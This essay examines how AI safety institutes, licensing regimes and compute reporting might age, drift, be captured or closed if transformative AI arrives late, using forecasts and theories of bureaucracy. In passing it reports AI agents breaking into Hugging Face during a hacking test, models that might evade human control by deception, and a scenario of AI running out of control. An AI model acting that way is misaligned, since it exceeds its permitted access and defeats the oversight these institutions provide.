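# What happens to institutions built for catastrophic AI risk if transformative AI comes late

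## The institutions, and what a late arrival would mean

Catastrophic-risk institutions are public bodies or legal regimes that exist mainly to deal with a rare, very large harm. Governments have had them for nuclear war, epidemics and reactor accidents for decades, and since 2023 have begun to build them for artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the case for the AI institutions rested on a forecast that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could arrive within years. It might instead take decades. The institutions would then have to keep preparing for something that had not happened, while working under politicians who did not found them and dealing with AI systems their founders never saw. No AI institution has existed that long, so predictions of how they would fare have to rely on theory and on the history of other bodies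 that guard against rare dangers.

The AI institutions are of three kinds: safety institutes, licensing regimes and compute reporting. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without power to block them. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. A licensing regime bars an activity until a regulator approves it. In September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Compute reporting requires developers to tell the government about AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, which laws measure in FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). President Biden introduced this requirement by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January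 2025.

All of them were created out of similar fears. Biden's order covered models that might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that might carry out powerful cyberattacks, or that might evade human control by deception. A few days later, twenty-eight countries and the European Union, meeting at Bletchley Park in England, declared jointly that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

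Waiting burdens different people to different degrees under each arrangement. Taxpayers pay for a safety institute's salaries and computing time. Compute reporting requires some paperwork from developers. A licensing regime can delay every product it covers, so companies have a reason to fight it in each year that passes without a disaster.

### What would count as arrival

Whether transformative AI is late depends on what counts as its arrival. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is about effects on the whole of society, and people might not agree that it fits until some years afterward. Hundreds of economists made the same comparison in an open letter of July 2026, writing that AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Economists warn of AI's impacts on economy, jobs*.

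In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay on planning under uncertainty, the philosopher Toby Ord counts AI as transformative when it could take over the world if it were misaligned (if its goals were not those its makers intended) and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Surveys of experts mostly ask about AI's abilities, not its effects. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" for AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the results of a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a narrower test. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional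 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor.

By December 2026, AI had advanced enough to make some of these definitions hard to apply. In February, an article in *Nature* had argued that existing models already qualified as AGI. Ord uses a stricter definition but calls the matter debatable. In May, a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute had just asked its panelists how long the tasks that models could complete would be by the end of the year. The median forecasts of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) were about three and a half hours.

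Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI progress at the company was about twice as fast as its historical pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Something like the doubling in Ord's definition had therefore arguably happened at one company, in one field. No comparable measurement exists for science and technology as a whole.

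Other definitions had not yet been met. "Every task" includes physical work, and even forecasters who were impressed by the models in November 2026 did not expect robots to fold laundry at human speed until the following year. The Industrial Revolution definition was even further from being met, because factories, schools and offices had not yet reorganized around the new machines.

Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley and plan for it, but as the haze thickens around them, they can't tell exactly when they entered it. This would make it hard to apply a law that gave a regulator new powers "once AGI exists", because people would be arguing over what counts as AGI just when the regulator needed those powers.

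A late arrival means transformative AI coming twenty or more years after an institution's founding, so in 2043 or later for one founded in 2023. The boundary is arbitrary. Ord recalls from an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people who spoke of "short" timelines meant ten to twenty years. An arrival that is late for the founders of today's institutes would have seemed only a little slow to the researchers who first worried about the problem.

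### Four ways to be late

Capabilities might stall near today's level because investors lose patience or current methods stop producing gains. An institute would still have work to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skill. That skill would still be available after a stall, and reproducing it would probably keep getting cheaper, so more developers would have it each year. The institute would routinely test models, warn the owners of vulnerable software and track who could build what. This work is useful, but an ordinary cybersecurity agency also does it, so a finance ministry could reasonably question paying for both.

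The evidence from late 2026 points away from a stall. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This doesn't show that no bottleneck exists, but the burden of proof has shifted to those who expect one.

Capabilities might keep improving slowly. This would be harder for an institute to handle than a stall, because its tests would go out of date without any particular year seeming like the time to act. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models and no transformers, the network design they use. If change continued at that rate, an institute that waited twenty years would have to replace most of its methods, and many of the people who know them, about twice. A reporting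 duty would need new thresholds just as often, and a licensing regime would need new approval criteria.

If law or international agreement held capabilities back, the institutions would themselves be producing the delay. They would inspect data centers, check that rival countries kept their promises, and decide who could train which systems. A safety institute with no power to block anything could help only with the inspections. The restraint would also be hard to defend politically, because if it worked, the public would see no catastrophe, while companies and patients' groups could name the products and medicines they were doing without. And if chips and research ideas piled up in the meantime, any loosening of the limits might release several years of progress at once, so the institutions would have to stay ready for that.

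AI might also be strong but spread slowly through the economy. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He regards AI as a normal technology in its effects, unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. If he is right, transformative AI could still be decades away when models in the laboratory are already far better than human experts.

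This last case matters more for institutions than it may seem to. A model that can break into a power company's network, or help an amateur obtain a pathogen, can do harm even if AI has not transformed the economy. The danger an institute was founded to address could therefore come early even if transformative AI came late, and the institute would have to work at full strength from the start while most people noticed no emergency. The cases can also mix, since one country might hold its developers back while developers in another progressed slowly.

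### Forecasts and what they are forecasts of

Small changes in a survey question shift AI forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. That question asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the 2023 survey asked about every *occupation* instead, the researchers gave even odds by 2116. The answers are 69 years apart, although an occupation is made of tasks and the two definitions are logically almost the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It adds that experts, whatever they know about AI, have no track record of predicting AGI that anyone could check.

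The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, questioned in April and May 2026, shows the same sensitivity to definitions. The experts gave AI a 35% chance of being as important as electricity by 2040, a 24% chance of being as important as agriculture, and an 11% chance of ranking with the rise of humans. These add up to 70% for electricity or more and 35% for agriculture or more. On the panel's strict definition of AGI, though, the median expert gave only an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that it existed, with a median date of 2050 if they ever did.

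Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil often stand for the two ends of the debate. Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research and runs out of control. Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, expects transformative AI to arrive later. Ord quotes both and notes that even Kokotajlo's distribution is very wide. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later.

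Both men have since revised their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, worked through the implications of METR's finding and put the speed-up due to AI alone at 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that value a less than 4% chance. They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it, will probably arrive in 2027. Erdil's dates come from a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published on November 27 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The two differed less than their reputations suggest. Erdil put the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

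| Forecaster and date | What is to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, 2023 | AI that does every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, with a quarter of the chance before 2039 and a quarter after 2065 |
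| Ord, 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of progress | median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, as given by Ord, 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Erdil, as given by Ord, 2026 | full automation of remote work | median 2045 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
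| Erdil, as given by Patel, November 2026 | full automation | median 2040 |

Recent progress makes a long wait less likely. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubling at Anthropic. Capability is roughly the product of training computation and the efficiency of the methods. If better methods alone account for the doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Better methods require both researchers' labor and experiments, which need computers. If labor and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labor must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy ideas are found first and later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If each advance speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far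 beyond human ability, within a year.

By the same reasoning, the acceleration could fade, mainly because each improvement may take more work than the last, so AI's contribution would have to keep growing just to hold the new pace. The evidence is also weaker than the headlines suggest. Anthropic had most of what METR found informative removed from the published report, and METR says much of the removed material could plausibly be read in several ways. Still, recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Eighteen months is a short record, but it is a reason to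 think that the panel's median of 2050 is too late.

For an institution founded in 2023, forecasts give a rough estimate of the chance of a late arrival, meaning 2043 or later. Multiplying the panel's medians gives about a 20% chance of strict AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which leaves 60% to 80% for 2043 or later. Ord's distribution leaves 10% to 50%, and Erdil's newest median leaves a little under half. Anyone persuaded by Lifland and colleagues would go lower than all of these. After the autumn's news, a range of 10% to 50% seems defensible, and governments insure against much less likely events. These forecasts are of AI's capability more than of its effects, which may come later.

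The likely reasons for a long wait have also changed. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that no one deliberately slows development by much, but they argue for slowing it, first through an industry-wide pause and later through an international agreement. As the evidence that AI is speeding up gets stronger, a stall becomes less plausible, and a late arrival is more likely to result from restraint or from slow adoption across the economy. An institution planning for a long wait should therefore expect that it will more likely be working alongside very capable machines, perhaps with the job of containing them, than in a field where progress has stalled.

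Ord warns that forecasters who name a year usually mean the middle of a wide range, but most listeners take it as a deadline. When the year passes without the predicted event, they write off the forecasters, and perhaps the whole community around them. Ord expected some of this in 2027, because the press had reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction. He also suggests that if transformative AI has still not come by 2035, those who worked on catastrophic risk may have lost much of their influence. The events of autumn 2026 have made an embarrassment in 2027 less likely, but they have also led serious people to name very near dates again. If an institute's founders justified it by such a date, its budget may come up for renewal when the forecast looks foolish, even though the danger is as real as before.

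### What can become of a waiting institution

An institution can keep its value by continuing to reduce the danger the government founded it to address, or at least by staying able to. A fair test is whether it would really help if transformative AI arrived next year. Other work need not count against it, since a safety institute that spends a quiet decade finding security flaws in software may be maintaining the skills it will need.

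Ossification happens when rules and methods stay fixed while the technology changes. An office might keep collecting reports on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation long after developers have learned to build dangerous models with less. This can happen without anyone choosing it, even when the staff are conscientious.

In mission drift, an institution shifts to work it was not founded to do. An institute that began with biological weapons might end up certifying chatbots for schools. When officials or politicians deliberately redirect an existing institution to new goals, political scientists call it "conversion". Such a change can be sensible, but it leaves the country with no one watching the original danger, and people may not realize it.

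Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Every safety institute needs developers' cooperation to do its work, because it depends on them for access to unreleased models and for people who understand those models. Cooperation becomes capture when it harms the public, for instance when an institute softens a finding to keep its access, or when a licensing office sets requirements that only established companies can meet.

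A body is terminated if a government closes it, or if it loses its name, place and functions together. A new name alone does not qualify.

The word "drift" is confusing in this field because scholars use it for two opposite things. Political scientists use "policy drift" to describe ossification, where a rule's effect changes because the world has changed and the rule's text hasn't. Mission drift happens when the institution itself moves away from its original purpose. A remedy for one may worsen the other, since a statute that binds an institute tightly to its founding task protects it from distraction but also makes it harder to change when the technology does.

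The outcomes can overlap, and whether a body survives is a poor guide to whether it is useful. An ossified reporting office may also be captured, and may last a long time because it troubles no one. Conversely, a government might close its safety institute and move the testers, with their methods and their access to unreleased models, into an intelligence agency. A register of abolished agencies would list the institute, though the country would still be testing models, and would omit the reporting office that collected forms about the wrong machines.

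## What theories of bureaucracy predict when the danger does not come

The main theories of how public bodies change came from studies of railroads, airlines, welfare programs and ordinary government departments. The agencies in those studies handled cases or claimants every day, while an institution that guards against a catastrophe may have very few. The theories are still useful for AI because each describes a mechanism, and we can check whether an AI institution has the features that mechanism depends on.

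### Ageing

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave the best-known account of how regulators decline in his 1955 book *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*. He divided the life of a regulatory commission into four stages. In gestation, some abuse angers the public, often for a couple of decades, until legislators pass a law. In youth, the staff are zealous but inexperienced, and they face companies with better lawyers. The public assumes that the law has solved the problem and stops paying attention. In maturity, the commissioners need political friends, and the regulated companies are almost the only people still following their work, so they learn to avoid fights. In old age, they mostly defend their procedures and the companies' position, and little changes until a scandal or an emergency revives public attention.

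The loss of public attention is the important step for an AI institution. A twenty-year wait would make that loss more likely, since no disaster would revive interest. AI institutes also had a very short gestation. Britain founded its institute about a year after ChatGPT appeared, so there had been no long campaign to organize a public that would later defend it. Bernstein gave the stages no fixed length, which makes the theory hard to refute, but an institute founded in 2023 could plausibly reach the stage he called maturity well before 2043.

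The evidence for the life cycle is mixed. Weingast (1978) tested it against rival theories by looking at how Congress funded several agencies, and found that groups other than the regulated producers influenced the budgets. Weingast called the results tentative but concluded that they ruled out the life cycle.

In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1964) looked inside organizations for the cause of their ageing. He assumed that officials act at least partly out of self-interest, and sorted them by what they want. Climbers want more power, income and prestige, and conservers want to keep what they have. Zealots are loyal to a narrow cause, advocates to a whole organization, and statesmen to society at large. Zealots often start a bureau, and climbers join while it is growing. Slower growth then leaves the conservers in charge, according to Kling's summary in *Anthony Downs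 on Personalities within Organizations*. Downs thought that older bureaus rarely die. They become more efficient, but they also add rules, resist change, widen their scope and put maintaining themselves ahead of doing their job well.

Zealots and ambitious researchers have good reasons to join a new safety institute, but fewer to stay for twenty years if nothing seems to be happening. Downs also argued that officials' biases lead bureaus toward simple, narrow policies that take too little account of uncertainty. Conservers would probably keep counting FLOP, because that is easier to administer than judging whether a new kind of model is dangerous.

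Downs also gives a reason to expect mission drift. He thought requests for a free service always rise until they use up the capacity of the agency that provides it. If an institute tests models for other parts of government at no charge, requests from hospitals, schools and the tax office could take up all its time. Each request would look reasonable, and an official with no catastrophe to work on would find it hard to refuse.

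All of this depends on growth slowing. If transformative AI is late because capabilities have stalled, an institute may well age as Downs describes. If AI is capable but spreads slowly, or if the institute is enforcing limits on developers, it would keep getting new problems and could keep attracting ambitious people. Downs's theory is therefore more worrying if capabilities stall, which the evidence from late 2026 makes less likely.

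### Capture by the industry

In Bernstein's account, companies win over a commission gradually. George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually acquires regulation in the first place, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. The state can compel people, which no company can lawfully do. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its products (or encourage products that go with them), and fix prices. Stigler thought keeping rivals out was often worth more than cash, since newcomers would claim a share of the cash. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since 1938.

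The industry wins because each company may gain or lose a great deal from a rule, while each consumer loses only a little from a bad one and has no reason to study it. A few companies can also organize more easily than millions of consumers. Most later writers on regulatory capture start from Stigler's article, though he never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

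By this logic, the risk of capture should depend on how much coercive power an institution has. A licensing regime for AI could keep new developers out and burden freely downloadable models that compete with paid ones. A safety institute that cannot block a product has much less to offer established developers, perhaps only a favorable report, and compute reporting offers them almost nothing. Under a licensing regime, the imbalance between public and industry interest grows during the wait, because the public loses interest with each quiet year while established developers still benefit from excluding rivals.

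Sam Peltzman, an economist who helped develop Stigler's theory, concedes in an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) that many industries have fought the laws that were supposed to benefit them. He thinks the theory is better at explaining what happens after a regulator exists. Companies spend money learning to live with the rules, and a large change would make that knowledge worthless. AI developers that opposed a licensing law in its first year might therefore defend it in its twentieth, because they would already have paid to comply and a newcomer would not.

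### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railroads. It was the first federal agency to regulate an important industry, and it became the standard example of capture. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". He wrote that its supervision satisfied the public but was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean further toward the railroads as it grew older. Bernstein and the political scientist Samuel Huntington both drew on the letter.

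Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that the letter proves very little, because it shows what one interested lawyer expected the Commission to do and not what the Commission did. The Commission's later history also counts against the view that the railroads captured it. Congress put interstate trucking under the Commission in 1935. By 1970, Peltzman writes, truckers and their unionized workers benefited most from the regulated prices, while the largest railroad by revenue had just filed for bankruptcy. If any industry had captured the Commission by then, it was trucking, which did not exist when Congress founded the Commission. An article in American Heritage gives a milder explanation, that so many early commissions seemed to fail because their sponsors had expected too much of them.

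In 1970 and 1971 Peltzman sat on a government committee that wanted more competition between trucks and railroads. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, killed the plan because the truckers' lobbying had frightened so many members. A few years later, as president, Ford demanded a deregulation bill within eighteen months, and within five years every item on the committee's agenda had become law. Peltzman argues that inflation had made falling prices politically valuable and that Congress had grown tired of paying for the railroads' losses. In *Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*, the legal scholar Paul Mahoney instead credits changes in how Congress was organized, which made it less able to supply rules that protected cartels. Congress finally closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995.

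The Commission outlived the problem it was founded to address by taking on a second industry, trucking. Organized beneficiaries, including the truckers, protected it until it became a political liability. A safety institute has no comparable group to defend it, which may make it harder to capture but also easier to close.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss propose a stricter test for regulatory capture because people have diagnosed it so freely. Anyone claiming that an industry has captured a regulator must give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, and show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to plausibly cause an appreciable part of it. Showing that companies benefit isn't enough. One reason, which Carpenter gives in the collection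 by Lancieri and colleagues, is that even an honest regulator may rationally trust established companies sooner than new ones because it knows more about them. An AI institute that had tested ten generations of one developer's models could approve the eleventh quickly without having been captured.

*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the same book, separates weak capture from strong. Capture is weak if a regulation's benefits, minus its costs and the loss that capture causes, stay above the minimum that makes the regulation worth having, and strong if they fall below it. Only strong capture justifies abolition or a completely new start. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and that companies now more often try to weaken rules ("corrosive" capture) than to use them against competitors. Capture can also be "cultural", when officials sincerely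 come to see the world as the industry does. This is a plausible risk for a safety institute, whose staff need years of contact with developers to understand the models.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition of capture exceptionally demanding because the public interest is so difficult to identify, and notes that Carpenter and Moss themselves can hardly name a case that meets it without controversy. AI makes the definition even harder to apply. Suppose that an institute halves the length of its tests in 2035 after developers complain. This betrays the public if the chance of catastrophe is high, but sensibly reduces waste if the chance is tiny. People will disagree about that chance during a long wait, so they will also disagree about whether the institute has been captured. The strict definition protects honest regulators from lazy accusations, but it could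 miss much real capture.

### Change without repeal

An institution can lose its purpose even if no company captures it and no legislature changes its founding law. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) describes how this works in American social policy. A law sets up a protection, the world changes so that the protection covers less of the danger, and opponents block attempts to update it. The result is policy drift, or ossification. In the early 1990s, for instance, private health insurance was covering fewer Americans, and reformers tried to extend coverage, but their opponents defeated the plan. Existing programs stayed formally the same, yet people had less protection.

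Drift is often a political choice, even though it looks like neglect. A developer that dislikes a reporting rule can block updates to its threshold instead of campaigning for repeal, which might attract attention. Over twenty years, the outdated threshold could make the rule ineffective.

Hacker describes two other routes, conversion and layering. Conversion is the deliberate form of mission drift. In layering, politicians leave the old institution alone and build a new one on top of it or beside it. A government might keep its safety institute but create a larger agency to promote AI, which then gets the money and the minister's time.

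The political scientists James Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, emphasize how far such slow changes can go. One of their examples is the British House of Lords, an assembly of hereditary aristocrats that survived into the democratic age. Their scheme for predicting which kind of change will occur depends on how easily opponents can veto a formal change, and on how much discretion officials have in applying the rules:

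| | Officials have little discretion | Officials have much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents can easily veto formal change | Layering | Drift |
| Opponents cannot easily veto it | Replacement of the old rules by new ones | Conversion |

A safety institute that a minister set up without a statute, and with a broad brief, belongs in the lower right corner, so the scheme predicts conversion. A licensing statute with fixed criteria belongs in the upper left, where the scheme predicts layering, with legislators adding new rules around the old ones. Biden's reporting rule also had a fixed threshold, but a president could remove it alone, as Trump did. For a reporting rule in a statute, Hacker's account suggests drift, because the law is hard to update, while Mahoney and Thelen's suggests layering. Both could happen, with an obsolete threshold surviving underneath newer rules.

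American fire departments show how an institution can convert to other work when a danger recedes. The economist Andrei Shleifer, in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, reports Josh Hurwitz's finding that the number of fires in the United States fell by 43% between 1987 and 2017, while the number of firefighters rose by 54%. Firefighters now also respond to medical emergencies alongside ambulances. Shleifer thinks this saves few lives, if any, but the firefighters' unions strongly support it. In the United Kingdom, the numbers of fires and firefighters both fell. So a body with less to do does not always find other work. Strong unions, which safety institutes lack, may partly explain why American fire departments did.

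### When a politician closes an agency

None of these theories explains very well why some agencies die. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) presents a mathematical model of a politician's decision whether to end an agency. The politician created the agency without knowing how good it would be. It may fail, meaning it bungles its task, or defect, meaning it acts against the politician's wishes. Both are rare, and the politician can learn about the agency only by watching for them.

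Carpenter and Lewis assume that failures follow a Poisson process: they arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the agency fails f times a year on average, the chance of exactly k failures in T years is

P(k) = e^(−fT) × (fT)^k / k!

An agency that fails once in ten years on average (f = 0.1) has a 14% chance of going twenty years without a failure. Defections follow the same formula with their own rate, d. Each event harms the politician by a random amount, and Z(t) is the total harm up to year t.

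The politician knows how costly an average agency is, say m per year, and compares this one with it:

S(t) = Z(t) − m × t

(The full formula also has a starting value, which is zero here.) S rises by a jump whenever the agency fails or defects, and falls steadily at all other times. The best policy is to close the agency the first time that S crosses a boundary:

boundary = a / [p × (m × p − a)] + cost of closing

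Here a is f + d, the agency's combined rate of trouble, and p is the sum of the parameters of the two cost distributions. In practice a politician can only estimate a. The first term is always positive, so the politician waits until the trouble clearly exceeds the cost of closing. Waiting longer makes sense because closure is practically irreversible, and another year might show that the agency is better than it looked.

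Suppose the average agency causes its politician one unit of trouble a year, and the boundary is at 8. A new agency would survive any scandal that caused less than 8 units. After five years without trouble, S is −5, and only a scandal causing more than 13 units would close the agency. After twenty years, it would take more than 28.

The model predicts that the hazard rate, the chance that an agency closes in a given year if it has survived until then, first rises and then falls. It starts at zero because politicians have not yet learned anything, rises as they identify bad agencies, and falls once most of the survivors are good. Downs's argument instead implies that the risk is highest at the start and only declines. Carpenter and Lewis found the rise and fall in data on US agencies. The model also predicts fewer closures when the government has a large deficit, since closing an agency costs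 money in the short run, and when different parties control Congress and the presidency, since they have to bargain over it. The data supported both predictions. A safety institute is easier to close because it has few employees and few organized supporters, so politicians would probably need less evidence against it before closing it.

The model covers only the agency's own failures and defections. The politician never revises a belief about whether the danger is real. Applying the model to years without a catastrophe is therefore an inference, and the result depends on what politicians count as a failure. If they count only mistakes, such as clearing an AI model that soon does serious harm or leaking a developer's secrets, the institute gains credit with them during quiet years and becomes more secure with age.

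Politicians might also count warnings that do not come true against an institute. Suppose an institute issues an alarming forecast every year, and each one causes a politician 1.5 units of embarrassment when nothing happens. S would then rise by half a unit a year and reach the boundary of 8 after sixteen years, even if the institute had done everything else well. An institute that wants to survive therefore has a reason to warn less often, although its job is to warn.

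### What twenty quiet years are evidence for

Politicians can also learn about the danger itself, and here the same evidence can lead careful people in opposite directions.

Some officials may think of an AI catastrophe as they would think of a major industrial accident: it has some constant chance of happening each year, but nobody knows what the chance is. They could describe their uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a standard choice for unknown rates. With shape 1 and rate 20, the weight on each possible yearly rate r is proportional to e^(−20r), and the average is 1/20, or 5%. The chance of seeing n quiet years, if the true rate is r, is e^(−rn). Bayes' rule says to multiply the two, which gives e^(−(20+n)r). This is another gamma distribution, and its average is

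estimated yearly rate = 1 / (20 + n)

After twenty quiet years, the estimate has fallen to 1/40, or 2.5%.

Other officials may expect transformative AI to arrive once, at some date within fifty years, with every year equally likely. They are in the position of someone waiting for a parcel that will certainly come this week. Each day without it makes the next day more likely. After n quiet years, 50 − n possible years remain, so

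chance in the next year = 1 / (50 − n)

This starts at 2% and reaches 3.3% after twenty quiet years.

| Quiet years so far | Unknown constant rate | One arrival within fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 40 | 1.7% | 10.0% |

The estimates cross after fifteen years. An institute that costs $100 million a year and would prevent $3.5 billion of damage if the event happened would be worth funding when the yearly chance of the event is above about 2.9%. Officials who believe the rate is constant would fund it for fifteen years and then close it. Officials who expect a single arrival would not fund it at first, but would want it from the sixteenth year on.

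The disagreement matters less when the stakes are very large. If the same institute would prevent $100 billion of damage, the yearly chance only has to exceed 0.1%, and even people who believe in a constant rate would keep paying for almost a thousand quiet years. The first twenty quiet years only halve their estimate. A finance ministry that closed the institute only because the years had been quiet would have to think that the institute prevents fairly little harm, or that the danger was small to begin with. The falling estimate does, however, affect whether a regulation is worth having despite capture. If a regulation has an expected benefit of 50, a cost of 20 and a loss from capture of another 20, it is still worth having, by 10. If the estimated danger halves, the benefit falls to 25 and the regulation does more harm than good.

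Neither view fits AI exactly. A terrorist's use of an existing model is something like an accident with a yearly rate, although the rate will change as models improve. The arrival of transformative AI is more like a single event, but few forecasters are certain that it will come within fifty years, and Ord's 80% interval extends to a century. If there is a real chance that it will come very late or never, each quiet year also makes those outcomes more likely, and the yearly chance of arrival may rise for a while and then fall. Officials can also see what models are able to do, and a year in which AI agents broke into another company's systems gave them evidence of danger even without a catastrophe. The simple calculations are closer to how a minister might reason after reading one page about the institute at budget time.

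### Success that looks like needlessness

The calculations above assume that the institution does not affect whether the catastrophe happens. If it does, quiet years are even harder to interpret because of the preparedness paradox, in which precautions work, nothing happens, and people conclude that the precautions were unnecessary.

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% a year without a licensing regime, and that the regime prevents nine catastrophes out of ten, leaving a risk of 1% a year. Now suppose instead that the risk was only ever 1% a year and the regime prevents nothing. In both cases the chance of twenty years without a catastrophe is about 82%, so such a record gives no evidence about which case is true. But closing the regime would raise the chance of a catastrophe within the next ten years from about 10% to about 65% in the first case, and leave it at about 10%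 in the second.

The usual illustration is the year 2000 computer problem. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and little went wrong on January 1. People still argue about whether the work prevented a disaster. Sceptics pointed out that countries that had spent much less also had few problems. Comparing protected places with unprotected ones is the right kind of evidence, but it may not be available for AI, because if one country's rules prevent the release of a dangerous model, every other country is safer too.

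Carpenter and Lewis, drawing on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, note that news organizations almost never report an agency's successes. For the agency's politicians, the best it can do is stay out of the news. A safety institute that persuades a developer to fix a dangerous flaw will often have to keep the details secret as well, so it cannot easily use its best work to defend its budget.

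The paradox excuses a quiet institution only to the extent that the institution could have prevented something. Shleifer's firefighters put out fires but do not stop them from starting, so their work cannot explain why there are fewer fires. A licensing regime that has refused dangerous models has a better claim to have caused the quiet than a safety institute that can only advise, and a reporting office has hardly any claim at all. Staff can support such a claim by citing specific flaws they found, the harm each could have done, and the changes developers made. An institute that cannot name any such case after twenty years should not take credit for the quiet, though it may still be needed in the future.

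### Where the theories can be wrong

The theories disagree most clearly about scandals. Bernstein expected a scandal or emergency to revive an old commission, while Carpenter and Lewis expect closures to follow visible failures. Both may be right if the public distinguishes disasters that prove the danger is real from those that prove the agency is incompetent. A catastrophe that an AI institute failed to foresee would prove both, and the theories do not predict which effect would be stronger.

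| Theory | Prediction for an AI institution that waits twenty years | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's life cycle | Public attention fades, and officials come to rely on developers for political support | An old institution that still confronts developers, without a recent scandal to push it |
| Downs on ageing | Cautious staff take over, rules multiply, the scope widens, and the institution survives | Ambitious newcomers and replaced methods after growth has stopped, or frequent closure of old bodies |
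| Stigler on capture | Leading developers use licensing to keep rivals out; bodies without coercive power interest them less | A licensing regime under which new developers enter easily and the leading ones keep losing disputes |
| Carpenter and Moss on capture | Capture varies between institutions and is usually weak | Documented industry pressure that regularly makes regulation worse than none |
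| Hacker on drift | Opponents block updates, and unchanged rules cover less of the danger | Regular updates to the rules in spite of organized opposition |
| Mahoney and Thelen on gradual change | Conversion of institutes with broad briefs and weak legal protection; layering around rigid statutes | Institutes of that kind that keep their original task while rigid statutes are converted |
| Carpenter and Lewis on closure | The risk of closure rises and then falls, and closures follow visible failures | A risk that only falls or only rises with age, or closures that have no connection with failures |
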